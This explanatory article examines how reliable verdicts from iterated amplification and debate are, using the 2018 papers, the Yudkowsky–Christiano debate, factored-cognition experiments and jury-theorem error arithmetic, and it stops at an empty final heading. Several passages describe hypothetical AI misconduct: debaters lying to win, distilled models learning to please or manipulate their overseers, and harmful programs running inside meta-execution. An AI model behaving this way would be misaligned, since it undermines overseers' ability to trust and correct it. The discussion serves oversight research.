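# How reliable are verdicts built from weak overseers in iterated amplification and debate?

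## How iterated amplification and debate produce verdicts

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training an AI system on questions that are too hard for the people who supervise it. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Each method relies on an overseer, which is a human or a weaker model standing in for one, whose judgments on small matters the designers are willing to use. In amplification, the overseer breaks a hard question into subquestions and passes them to copies of the model being trained. In debate, two models argue about the question, and the overseer, called the judge, decides which of them won. The answer or score that either method returns for a question is its verdict. A verdict may rest on thousands of small judgments, and it can be false even if each of them is sensible.

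Iterated amplification and debate are both meant for tasks that lack a training signal, a measure of how well a model is doing. For the board game Go, a program can count the score. For photographs, a person can supply the right label. Most people can also tell whether a strangely built simulated robot has done a backflip, even though nobody could steer it through one by hand. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe tasks where none of these approaches works, because no single person can perform the task or understand enough of it to judge an attempt. Their examples are economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the design of a city's transit system.

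Waiting to see how the transit system turns out takes ten years per data point, so people usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the proxy for long-term benefit to society is user satisfaction, and a system trained hard for high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the raters.

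### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert (the overseer) and X for the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system in which H works on a question with help from several copies of X. Amplification means answering a question through this composite. Distillation means training X to give the composite's answers directly.

1. The system draws a question Q from a prepared distribution of questions.
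2. H poses a subquestion Q1, and a copy of X returns a subanswer A1. H reads it, poses Q2, and so on for a fixed number of rounds k. Then H writes an answer A to the original question. The system stores the whole transcript (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
3. Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining subanswers. H′ and X together then produce question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
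4. X learns from those pairs to answer Q with A, without the intermediate steps.

All four processes run continuously in parallel. At the start, X answers at random, so H has to ignore its subanswers. H can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to answer those. Once X can handle the simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones. X learns these too, which lets H answer harder questions still. At any moment the composite is only modestly better than X alone, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

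In a small example from their experiments, a shuffling rule σ sends each of 64 items to some other position, and the question is where item x ends up after twelve applications. H asks one copy of X where x is after six applications and gets y. H then asks another copy where y is after six applications, and reports that as the answer. Answers for six applications had earlier come from combining two answers for three, and answers for three from a few single look-ups. H only needs to know how to halve the problem and pass a result along.

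*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, uses the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as its main analogy for the loop. AlphaGo Zero searches many moves ahead with the help of a neural network, trains the network to predict the result of the search, then searches again with the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no external standard for a good answer. The standard depends only on how H splits questions and combines the answers to the parts. If H combines them badly, X learns to reproduce the bad combination.

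If distillation lost nothing and the loop went on forever, X would answer as H would with X's help, and this X in turn would answer as H would with X's help. Christiano calls this limit HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", a tree of humans who can each put subquestions to further such humans. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes time as stopping for each human while the people below her work, so every answer seems to arrive instantly. If each human asks two subquestions, ten levels contain 1,023 humans. The people at the bottom answer their questions unaided, and each of their answers is a leaf judgment.

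No one can build HCH, and a trained model only approximates it. The guide uses chess as an example of where the two must differ. An HCH tree could in principle play perfectly by assigning a branch to every possible continuation, but a model that has to answer in one go can do so only if there is a shortcut through that search for it to learn. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also lists the conditions the scheme needs to work: neither distillation nor the composite may introduce aims that the overseer lacks, and at least some humans must be able to get arbitrarily far by delegating. It is not known whether real questions break down well enough for the last condition to hold.

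### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy problems: repeatedly applying a permutation, evaluating a variable that depends on a chain of earlier assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which labelled group a point belongs to. A hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human, H. In each problem, X had access to a large body of facts, such as a whole network, while H received only questions and answers.

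The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trained the same kind of model on ground truth (correct answers known independently of any overseer). Amplification solved all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly, and used about twice the computation per question. But it needed far less from an outside expert. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called on the expert, H, between 6,000 times (for the chain of assignments) and 24,000 times (for distances in a network). It needed fewer because H′, the model trained to imitate H, only had to learn how to split questions and recombine answers.

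These figures are good evidence that X can learn from a target that keeps changing without the process breaking down, which was far from obvious beforehand. They are also a small warning, because at every depth X was less accurate than the composite it was imitating. The composite, in turn, was slightly less accurate on questions at each new depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because one right answer now required several right subanswers.

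The experiments provide no evidence about the reliability of overseers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that humans would produce. They chose domains where the correct answer could be computed so that they could check the results, but the method is meant for domains where it cannot. They trained X by imitation, though they expected many real applications to learn a reward from the composite instead. They could also specify in advance a distribution of questions that covered every subquestion H would ask, which a designer working on transit policy could not do.

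The hard-coded H split tasks using methods known to work, and it automatically received correct answers to basic factual questions, such as whether two points share an edge. Serious errors could therefore come only from the learning, not from the decompositions or the leaf judgments. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the research, states the two assumptions this setup leaves untested: that a human can identify the smaller components of a given piece of a task, and that a human can do the very small pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

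### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the shortage differently. An overseer who cannot produce an answer may still recognise a good one. If the answer has a flaw too subtle for the overseer to notice, a second system might point it out. But that criticism could itself be wrong, and then someone has to point that out. The paper proposes letting the exchange continue until it reaches something the overseer can decide.

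In the basic debate game, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. Their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In training, one model can play both sides and improve by competing against itself. After training, the model can skip the debate and just give its opening answer, because it has learned to choose an answer it could defend.

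Debate depends on the assumption that, in the game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. If this holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and two debaters who both do so are at equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They support it partly with theorems about idealised judges, and the assumptions behind those theorems need separate examination.

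The game differs from debates between people in two ways. Neither debater is assigned a side, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. One refuted point is also enough to lose. The critic may attack a single step, and the judge decides the whole debate on it, whereas a school debater is penalized for leaving some of her opponent's arguments unanswered. According to the guide, if a capable critic could have attacked any step but chose this one and failed, she probably could not have done better elsewhere. This inference depends on the critic's ability, since a weak critic may have missed the real flaw.

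### One question under both schemes

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure of Bali after the second statement and could have felt equally sure of Alaska after the third. The debaters never discuss the beaches, the weather in February or Hawaii. If Alice switched her answer to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali would still be a sufficient answer to her original choice of Alaska.

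To answer the same question with amplification, the overseer might split a list of a thousand places in two, ask one copy of X for the best place in the first half and another for the best in the second, and compare the two replies. Each copy has learned from an overseer who did the same with a shorter list, so the underlying tree is about ten levels deep. In a debate, two statements can be enough if the judge can rank any pair of places correctly, because if Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win.

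In iterated amplification, an overseer choosing between a trip to Alaska and one to Bali can ask copies of X how warm each place is, what flights cost and whether her documents are in order. The copies may answer every question correctly, but she has to think to ask about her passport. In debate, Alice, one of the debaters, brings up the passport because it wins her the game.

The main structural difference is whether whoever answers a subquestion has a stake in the top question. In amplification, each subquestion goes to an independent copy of the model, which has no stake in whether the final answer is Alaska or Bali. The copies are independent only in what each is working towards, so they can still share the same mistake. In debate, each subanswer comes from a debater who is using it to support one side's answer to the top question. The overseer in amplification therefore gets disinterested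 answers, but only to the questions she thought of. A judge in a debate doesn't have to think of the relevant question, because a debater raises it, but the answer comes from someone who wants to win. She relies on the other debater, who also wants to win, to expose the answer if it is false.

The difference also affects which errors come up in training. Irving wrote in a forum discussion that a human may find it hard to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw in an amplification tree. Another participant added that amplification may never train on an error deep in the tree, whereas a debater with something to gain can steer the exchange towards it. The guide describes amplification as training on local slices of the tree, each a question and the subquestions just below it, and debate as training on one path from top to bottom.

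Irving and colleagues note that the two methods could be made more alike. One could train the part of amplification that asks questions to look for inconsistencies in the answers, which would bring it close to debate, or train debaters on statements written by humans, which would move debate toward amplification.

### Three places where a verdict can go wrong

With unlimited time, someone could follow every branch of the breakdown down to the leaf judgments and combine everything on the way back up, instead of sampling a path or a slice. We call the result the full computation. Both schemes approximate it with much less work. A verdict is reliable to the extent that it is true, and three gaps separate the verdict of an actual trained system from the truth.

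The first gap is between the truth and the answer the full computation gives. Suppose the traveller firmly believes that expedited passports take two weeks, when they take six, and treats this as something she can judge for herself. Following every branch will not help her, because the error is in a leaf judgment and an exhaustive search passes it upwards along with everything else. Faulty ways of splitting a question or combining the pieces also cause this gap.

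The next gap is between the full computation and what the protocol yields under ideal play. A debate follows a single line of argument, but Alaska might be the better choice because of a dozen small advantages, none decisive alone. Irving and colleagues concede that debate handles such cases awkwardly. They propose that one debater summarize all the considerations and the other attack any entry in the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, and they are unsure about other cases. For amplification, the counterpart of ideal play is distillation without loss, and the gap that remains is mainly whatever a limit on the tree's depth cuts off.

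The third gap is between ideal play and what a trained system does. A real Bob may never have learned about expedited passports, in which case Alaska wins by default. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest and only occasionally miss an argument, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. In amplification, the third gap is the loss in distillation, which is the one thing the 2018 experiments measured.

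Irving drew a similar division in a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving that presents a newer debate protocol. He described amplification and debate as accelerated ways of evaluating a large computation, and split their safety into two questions. The first is whether the unaccelerated computation and every slight variation of it are safe. The second is whether training for debate produces one of those variations. He wrote that systematic bias in humans can make the answer to the first question no before anyone gets to the second. The first question corresponds roughly to the first gap, but is broader because it also covers the variations. The second covers the other two gaps together. Keeping the gaps separate is useful because different kinds of evidence bear on them. A theorem about optimal play can address the second gap without resolving the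 third. An experiment that scores verdicts against ground truth measures the sum of all three, so a wrong verdict alone doesn't show which gap caused it.

### Soundness and completeness

A scheme is sound if false claims do not win, and complete if true claims can win. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound and one who accepts every claim is perfectly complete.

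*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines completeness and soundness precisely. The first debater argues that a claim x is true, the second argues against it, and the first debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts x. Completeness requires that for every true x the first debater has a strategy that runs within a set time limit and wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness is the corresponding requirement for the second debater, who must have a strategy for every false x that keeps the probability of acceptance at or below some s, well below c, whatever the first debater does.

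A failure of soundness is more dangerous than a failure of completeness. When completeness fails, debate cannot establish some true answers, and a well-run debate on those questions would end in an admission of ignorance. When soundness fails, a false verdict looks the same as a true one. Irving and colleagues call honest ignorance fine and successful lies potentially disastrous. They want the judge to reward an admission of ignorance if the debater can defend it against an opponent who claims that the question is answerable. The two properties can also require different assumptions to prove. Brown-Cohen and Irving need an extra assumption about the structure of arguments to show that an honest debater can win in their protocol, but not to show that a dishonest one gains almost nothing.

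Proofs of soundness or completeness take the judge's leaf judgments as given. "True" in such a proof means true according to the full computation, which relies on those judgments, so a protocol can be formally sound and complete and still produce a wrong verdict if the judgments are wrong.

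## Whether many weak, well-meaning parts make a capable and aligned whole

People give wrong leaf judgments for many reasons besides dishonesty. Suppose every overseer and helper sincerely tries to give a useful answer. Researchers call an agent aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want. It is still unclear whether a large system of aligned agents is itself aligned, or whether it can answer questions that none of its members could answer alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued with Christiano about both points in 2018. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains Yudkowsky's objections, interspersed with Christiano's replies.

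The case for amplification has four premises.

1. The parts are aligned. The human overseer and the copies of the model that assist her try to help, and do not try to steer the result somewhere else.
2. Combining the parts adds capability. Enough of them, each doing a small piece of work, can answer questions far beyond any one of them.
3. Combining the parts adds no harmful optimisation. Optimisation is a search for whatever scores best on some measure. It does harm when the measure differs from what people want and the search is strong enough to exploit the difference.
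4. The steps can be repeated. Distillation keeps the model aligned, so the new model can be the helper in the next round.

If all four hold, each round starts with an aligned helper and ends with a more capable one that is still aligned. Christiano did not claim to have shown that they hold. He called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties and disagreed mainly about how hard they would be to overcome.

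### Aligned parts in a system nobody oversees

Yudkowsky first argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, which he expected Christiano to accept. He reversed a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The man follows them so well that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but then the man's preferences don't affect the system either. If the room orders dinner, his preferences don't influence the choice of dish, because he doesn't know he is ordering dinner.

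On this view, people can apply their values only to what they understand. Christiano once described amplification without distillation to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with none of them having the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Letting these people break the rules when their conscience told them to would not help much, because they could not tell when to object to a computation without knowing what it was for.

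Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in a way that introduces none, and repeat. His argument therefore requires that nothing in the process creates pressure towards misalignment, which is hard to check because one overlooked source is enough to break the argument.

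A commenter under the post objected that such pressure obviously exists, since even people hired to act for someone else often pursue their own interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and did not claim to have done so. He named three ways it could return. The humans may have to optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors, and may optimise for the wrong thing. Ideas that spread easily may come to dominate the tree. And a human's responses may sometimes start to serve a harmful goal, either at random or in unusual situations. If everyone is honest, the spread of ideas is the most troubling of these, because a persuasive but mistaken argument will still reach every part of the tree when everyone who reads it passes it on in good faith.

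Whether the parts are aligned also depends on the task, since an agent can be aligned for one task and not for another. A spam filter that can only move messages between two folders may behave perfectly, but that is weak evidence about how it would behave if it could also send messages. Each round of amplification gives the new model harder tasks and more options than the old one had, so good behaviour in the previous round doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

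Well-meaning helpers may also lack the context they need. A helper asked to find the cheapest builder may do so honestly without knowing that the building is a hospital and that a delay would endanger patients. The overseer could send every helper the full background, but the scheme was meant to let them work without it.

### Could people who know only arithmetic invent Hessian-free optimisation?

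Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name something a system like Christiano's could never do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, which trains a neural network using the curvature of its error without writing out the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. He chose it because he knew of no everyday picture that would convey the idea. A person can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he believed that nobody could use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, let alone invent it, without understanding calculus mathematically.

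In his challenge, the system consists of copies of one agent, and each copy runs for at most a day in total. The agent is clever but starts with only arithmetic, and by the end of the day it can understand algebra. No copy runs long enough to learn calculus, so it is hard to see which of them could have the idea.

The copies could still arrive at the method by operating a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. If the rules amounted to an intelligent program, that program might invent the method. But the copies would then be like an immortal dog trained to work the machine, as Yudkowsky put it, and their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

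Christiano did not explain how the copies would do it. He said he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed testing this on simple tasks where they expected different results. He expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He also thought experiments could demonstrate things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, though machine learning was then nowhere near developing new algorithms by itself.

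Yudkowsky also argued that amplification cannot keep improving forever. A Go-playing network might choose better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. One could train a second network to jump straight to where the first would be after 100 steps, then continue from there and repeat. This would save time but never get past the point where the original stops improving. AlphaGo avoids this limit because the rules of Go settle who won, but amplification can be no better than its humans would be with unlimited time to think. Christiano agreed, but did not consider this a strong objection because he thought the limit was high enough.

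In the comments under the post, the disagreement came down to how much time each person gets. One commenter, who doubted the scheme, found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could do what one scientist does in a year. He doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although together they would have about 190 years of thinking time. Ten minutes is too short to learn what the others have found, whereas someone with a week can do that in a day or two and still have time to add to it.

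A defender of amplification replied that nobody has to catch up if the knowledge can be divided among people. One person could track constraint A and another constraint B, while a third worked with "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing the details of either. He argued that anything people can write down formally can be divided this way, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster.

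Formal knowledge is the easier case for amplification, though. A skilled translator may know that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to say why, and she has to see the whole sentence to know it. The defender accepted that amplification cannot recover this skill by asking her about one small piece at a time. The tree would have to learn it again from examples. He thought a good method for learning from data would be enough, even if the tree had no access to what people had already learned.

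### Programs that none of the participants understand

Christiano offered prizes in 2018 for criticism of his approach, and one reply developed the image of people operating a machine into a more technical objection about meta-execution. In this form of amplification, each agent sees only a short message, which can include pointers to further material that the agent can pass on without reading. Christiano hoped that short messages would protect the agents by limiting how much manipulation an attacker could include.

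The critic argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. One pointer could hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape and another the position of its reading head, and the agents could update both step by step. Each agent would see only a small, harmless operation, while the system as a whole ran whatever program the input described.

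The critic accepted that a particular team of agents might never behave like this, even if the framework allows it. But systems tend to become Turing complete by accident. In an attack called return-oriented programming, an intruder who cannot add code to a program takes control of it by stringing together fragments of its existing code. A system flexible enough to answer general questions might be open to something similar. Short messages could even make this harder to notice, because no agent would see enough of the input to recognise an attack.

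Turing completeness, which every laptop has, is dangerous only if a harmful program could get into the system. Such a program could come from an outside attacker or from inside the system, where a team stuck on a hard problem might turn to a blind search because it works. Yudkowsky worried about a system so large that it amounts to a search for whatever its members approve of. If such a system became much more intelligent than the people giving approval, he expected it to learn to manipulate them.

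A fairly innocent habit could have the same effect. Suppose an overseer asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans she likes as quickly as possible. After a few rounds, the model may be very good at pleasing her, even though neither she nor the original copies meant to deceive anyone.

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". The defender in the comments proposed checking the products of any powerful search before using them. If the humans cannot find a creative idea by working in small steps, they can generate many candidates and test each one. If they have a theory that predicts well but none of them understands it, they can examine it for signs that it is pursuing a goal. He thought these checks would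 be easier than the work being checked. A dangerous theory has to reason about how to subvert the system in order to do harm, and he expected a team working in small pieces to be able to follow that reasoning.

So the defence against harmful optimisation depends on the same assumption as the case for capability. If small pieces are not enough to design a new algorithm, there is little reason to think they are enough to find out what an unfamiliar one is doing.

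### Repeating the process with imperfect copies

In practice, most of the helpers would be models trained to imitate people or amplified teams of people. Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's work, because an exact copy of a decent person would be just as decent. Training a model on a measure of success doesn't guarantee this. For instance, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it does anything else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

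But exact imitation is very hard. Yudkowsky argued that building a Go program that beats Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Japanese master, is easier than building one that a scholar cannot tell apart from him. A model able to imitate a person in every respect would probably have to be more capable than any person, and its designers would need to trust it before they had a method for making it trustworthy. The safety of a looser imitation depends on how it differs from the original. A copy known to be slightly less intelligent and otherwise the same is fairly safe. But if we know only that people cannot tell the copy from the original, it could differ in any way they fail to notice.

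Christiano agreed that exact imitation was not plausible and said he did not rely on it. He wanted a more capable overseer to inspect how the new model reaches its decisions, and separate methods for finding situations in which it would behave badly. The copies would make plenty of mistakes, but he aimed for training errors to make them less competent without making them malicious. He said that if Yudkowsky could persuade him that either kind of check was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The more capable overseer has to come from amplification, so this defence also fails if combining small pieces of work does not add enough capability.

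### Tests of factored cognition

The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people can answer hard questions when each of them sees only a small piece. The replies about capability, harmful optimisation and imperfect copies all depend on it. It can be tested with ordinary people and existing models.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran some of the most direct tests. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Their combined judgments exposed some of the arguments for false claims, because participants picked out implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five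 steps. The researchers expected larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and better guidelines to help. Still, the participants were honest, the material was easy and the trees were tiny, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on trees of thousands of judgments.

OpenAI tried decomposition on a longer task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021), training a model to summarise passages of a book, then those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read it rated about 5% of the finished summaries as good as an average human summary. Even the better ones often read like lists of events. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task, because whoever summarises chapter three cannot know that a minor detail will matter in chapter thirty.

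Results improve when people can revise the decomposition. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023), also at Ought, had language models answer questions about scientific papers through a series of smaller steps, then looked for the steps that failed and broke those down further. Accuracy in describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose to 65%, from 25% with a less finely divided method. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see which decompositions worked. An overseer can't check decompositions this way when nobody can answer the question.

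The most extreme recent example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each language model call chose a single move and saw only the current position and the previous move. By having several calls vote on every move, the researchers completed the puzzle without a mistake.

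This is strong evidence that weak parts can carry out a very long procedure reliably. It does much less to answer Yudkowsky's challenge, because the researchers supplied the strategy and no model had to discover how to solve the puzzle. The models followed known rules one step at a time, much like the people in his bureaucracy.

Nobody demonstrated anything like the Hessian-free example in the years just after the exchange. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a defender of amplification predicted that people would learn to break such tasks into tiny pieces without merely acting as parts of a machine, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, in reply to another reader, he conceded that the demonstrations had not appeared. He was still happy with the progress on simpler questions, such as physics problems, but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

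John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the experience of real organisations should have made people doubt the hypothesis from the start. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), which he presents as a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions, he compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of HCH say that everyone in it is trying to help, unlike real bureaucrats, but Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too. He thinks bureaucracies perform badly because coordination is hard and work is difficult to divide into pieces that fit back together, and that both problems remain even when everyone is honest.

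A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed to companies as a more hopeful example. Companies do things that no employee could do alone, and they are usually only moderately misaligned. He attributed this to executives having a rough picture of the whole. The person at the top of an HCH tree might have a similar picture. But an executive can also see whether the product works and whether customers buy it, while HCH has to judge its answers without that kind of outside feedback.

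### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

The disagreement was still open eight years later. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute discussion between Yudkowsky and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. They began by taking turns stating a belief while the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people, to be more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight, the general name for methods such as amplification and debate that aim to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

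Irving is optimistic, but not because he believes honest parts are enough. In a written comment on debate, he lists conditions that an argument has to meet, including that the first debater knows how to answer claims correctly. He also thinks that most studies of scalable oversight since the original work have been too underpowered to detect arguments whose flaws are hidden somewhere in the breakdown, so a good result in one of them would not rule the problem out. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets built to look for such arguments.

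## When combining fallible judgments reduces error

Every overseer makes mistakes, so the reliability of a large tree of judgments depends on how those mistakes combine. If one of three people misreads a log file and the other two read it correctly, a majority vote gives the right answer, but voting doesn't help if all three misread it in the same way. If a plan needs a hundred steps, one mistake may be enough to ruin it.

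### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summing over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

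Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k people who cast them. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1 if two conditions hold. The competence condition is that p is the same for everyone and above one half. The independence condition is that knowing whether one person is right gives no information about whether anyone else is.

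If 101 overseers are each right 60% of the time, about 61 of them vote correctly on average, and chance typically shifts that number by about five. The correct side therefore rarely drops below the 51 votes it needs, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each overseer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei write in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2025) that the theorem "rests on a knife's edge" for this reason.

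A verdict's reliability also depends on the margin of the majority. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. The total number of voters does not appear in the formula, so an 8–6 split is exactly as reliable as two advisers who agree, and a 51–50 split among 101 overseers is as reliable as a single overseer.

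When some voters are more accurate than others, a simple majority wastes information. The best weight for each independent voter is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The weight is negative for someone who is usually wrong. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five experts, three of them right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The best weights give the strongest expert more weight than the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time.

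People rarely know these probabilities exactly. But in the same example, a person who is right only 60% of the time can choose weights based on how often each expert would agree with her, which makes the group right 89.8% of the time. This is encouraging for an overseer who has to decide which helpers to trust, but it depends on the experts' mistakes being independent of one another and of the mistakes of the person rating them.

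### Questions that mislead everyone

Voters who never influence each other may still not be independent in the sense the theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their votes can still have common causes, such as the same evidence, language or methods. For example, two overseers in separate rooms who read the same misleading document will tend to make the same mistake.

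One way to repair the theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. Among questions with the same evidence and the same pitfalls, the remaining errors may be independent. But the competence condition then has to hold separately for each kind of question, and there are surely some kinds that most people get wrong. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because making independence more plausible makes competence less plausible.

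Suppose that 10% of questions mislead everyone in the same way, so that each of the 101 overseers is right 60% of the time on ordinary questions but 40% of the time on misleading ones. The majority is then right on 98% of the ordinary questions and 2% of the misleading ones, or about 88% overall. Adding overseers moves the majority's accuracy toward 100% on ordinary questions and toward zero on misleading ones, so its overall accuracy can never exceed 90%.

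This ceiling is easy to miss. Each overseer in the example is right on 58% of all questions. From that figure alone, someone assuming independence would expect a majority of 101 overseers to be right about 95% of the time, and a majority of a thousand to be nearly infallible. Measuring how similar the overseers are might not reveal the ceiling either, because the correlation between any two overseers' errors is only about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the probability of meeting a question on which its members are more often wrong than right, and this probability sets the ceiling.

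Voting still helps here, because 88% is much better than 58%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Their theorem weakens Condorcet's competence condition to allow some questions to mislead people, as long as questions lead people towards the truth at least as often, and as strongly, as away from it.

A systematic error is one that overseers make in the same direction on the same kind of question. It may come from a human bias, and a debater can deliberately look for it. Adding overseers with the same weakness at every leaf of an amplification tree does not remove it.

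### Errors in a chain of steps

Breaking a question into steps can also create errors that no single overseer would have made. Suppose a verdict depends on 100 steps that all have to be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time. The probability that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a ten-level HCH tree needed correct answers from all 1,023 of its humans, and each was independently 99% reliable, it would get them about three times in 100,000. Few real arguments are this fragile, because a conclusion with several independent lines of support can still hold if one fails.

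Voting on each step greatly reduces error if the errors are independent. Suppose a copy of a model is wrong 10% of the time, and three copies vote on a yes-or-no question. Exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If three such groups each cast their majority answer as a vote, the error rate falls to about 0.2%. Each layer of voting reduces a small error rate ε to roughly 3ε².

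In the 100-step chain, taking the majority of three independent votes on every step cuts the error per step from 1% to about 0.03%. All 100 steps are then correct 97% of the time instead of 37%, but the voting takes three times the work.

The vote has to come while the individual judgments are still more reliable than a coin toss. Running the whole chain three times and voting on the final answers takes the same amount of work, but it can make the result less reliable than a single run. If a broken chain always produces the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, each run is right only 37% of the time, and the majority of three is right about 30% of the time.

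This idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in a 1956 paper how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating signals and taking majorities. He also allowed for errors in the device that takes the vote. If that device errs with probability ε, three inputs with an error rate of η produce an output with an error rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With a voting device that fails 1% of the time, repeated voting reduces a 10% error rate to slightly over 1%, where it stays. If the device fails more than one time in six, repeated voting moves the error rate toward 50%, which is no better than chance.

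In amplification, an overseer may serve as the voting device, deciding whether three differently worded answers agree. She can get this wrong, so even with independent helpers the tree cannot be much more reliable than she is at comparing answers.

### Reliability amplification

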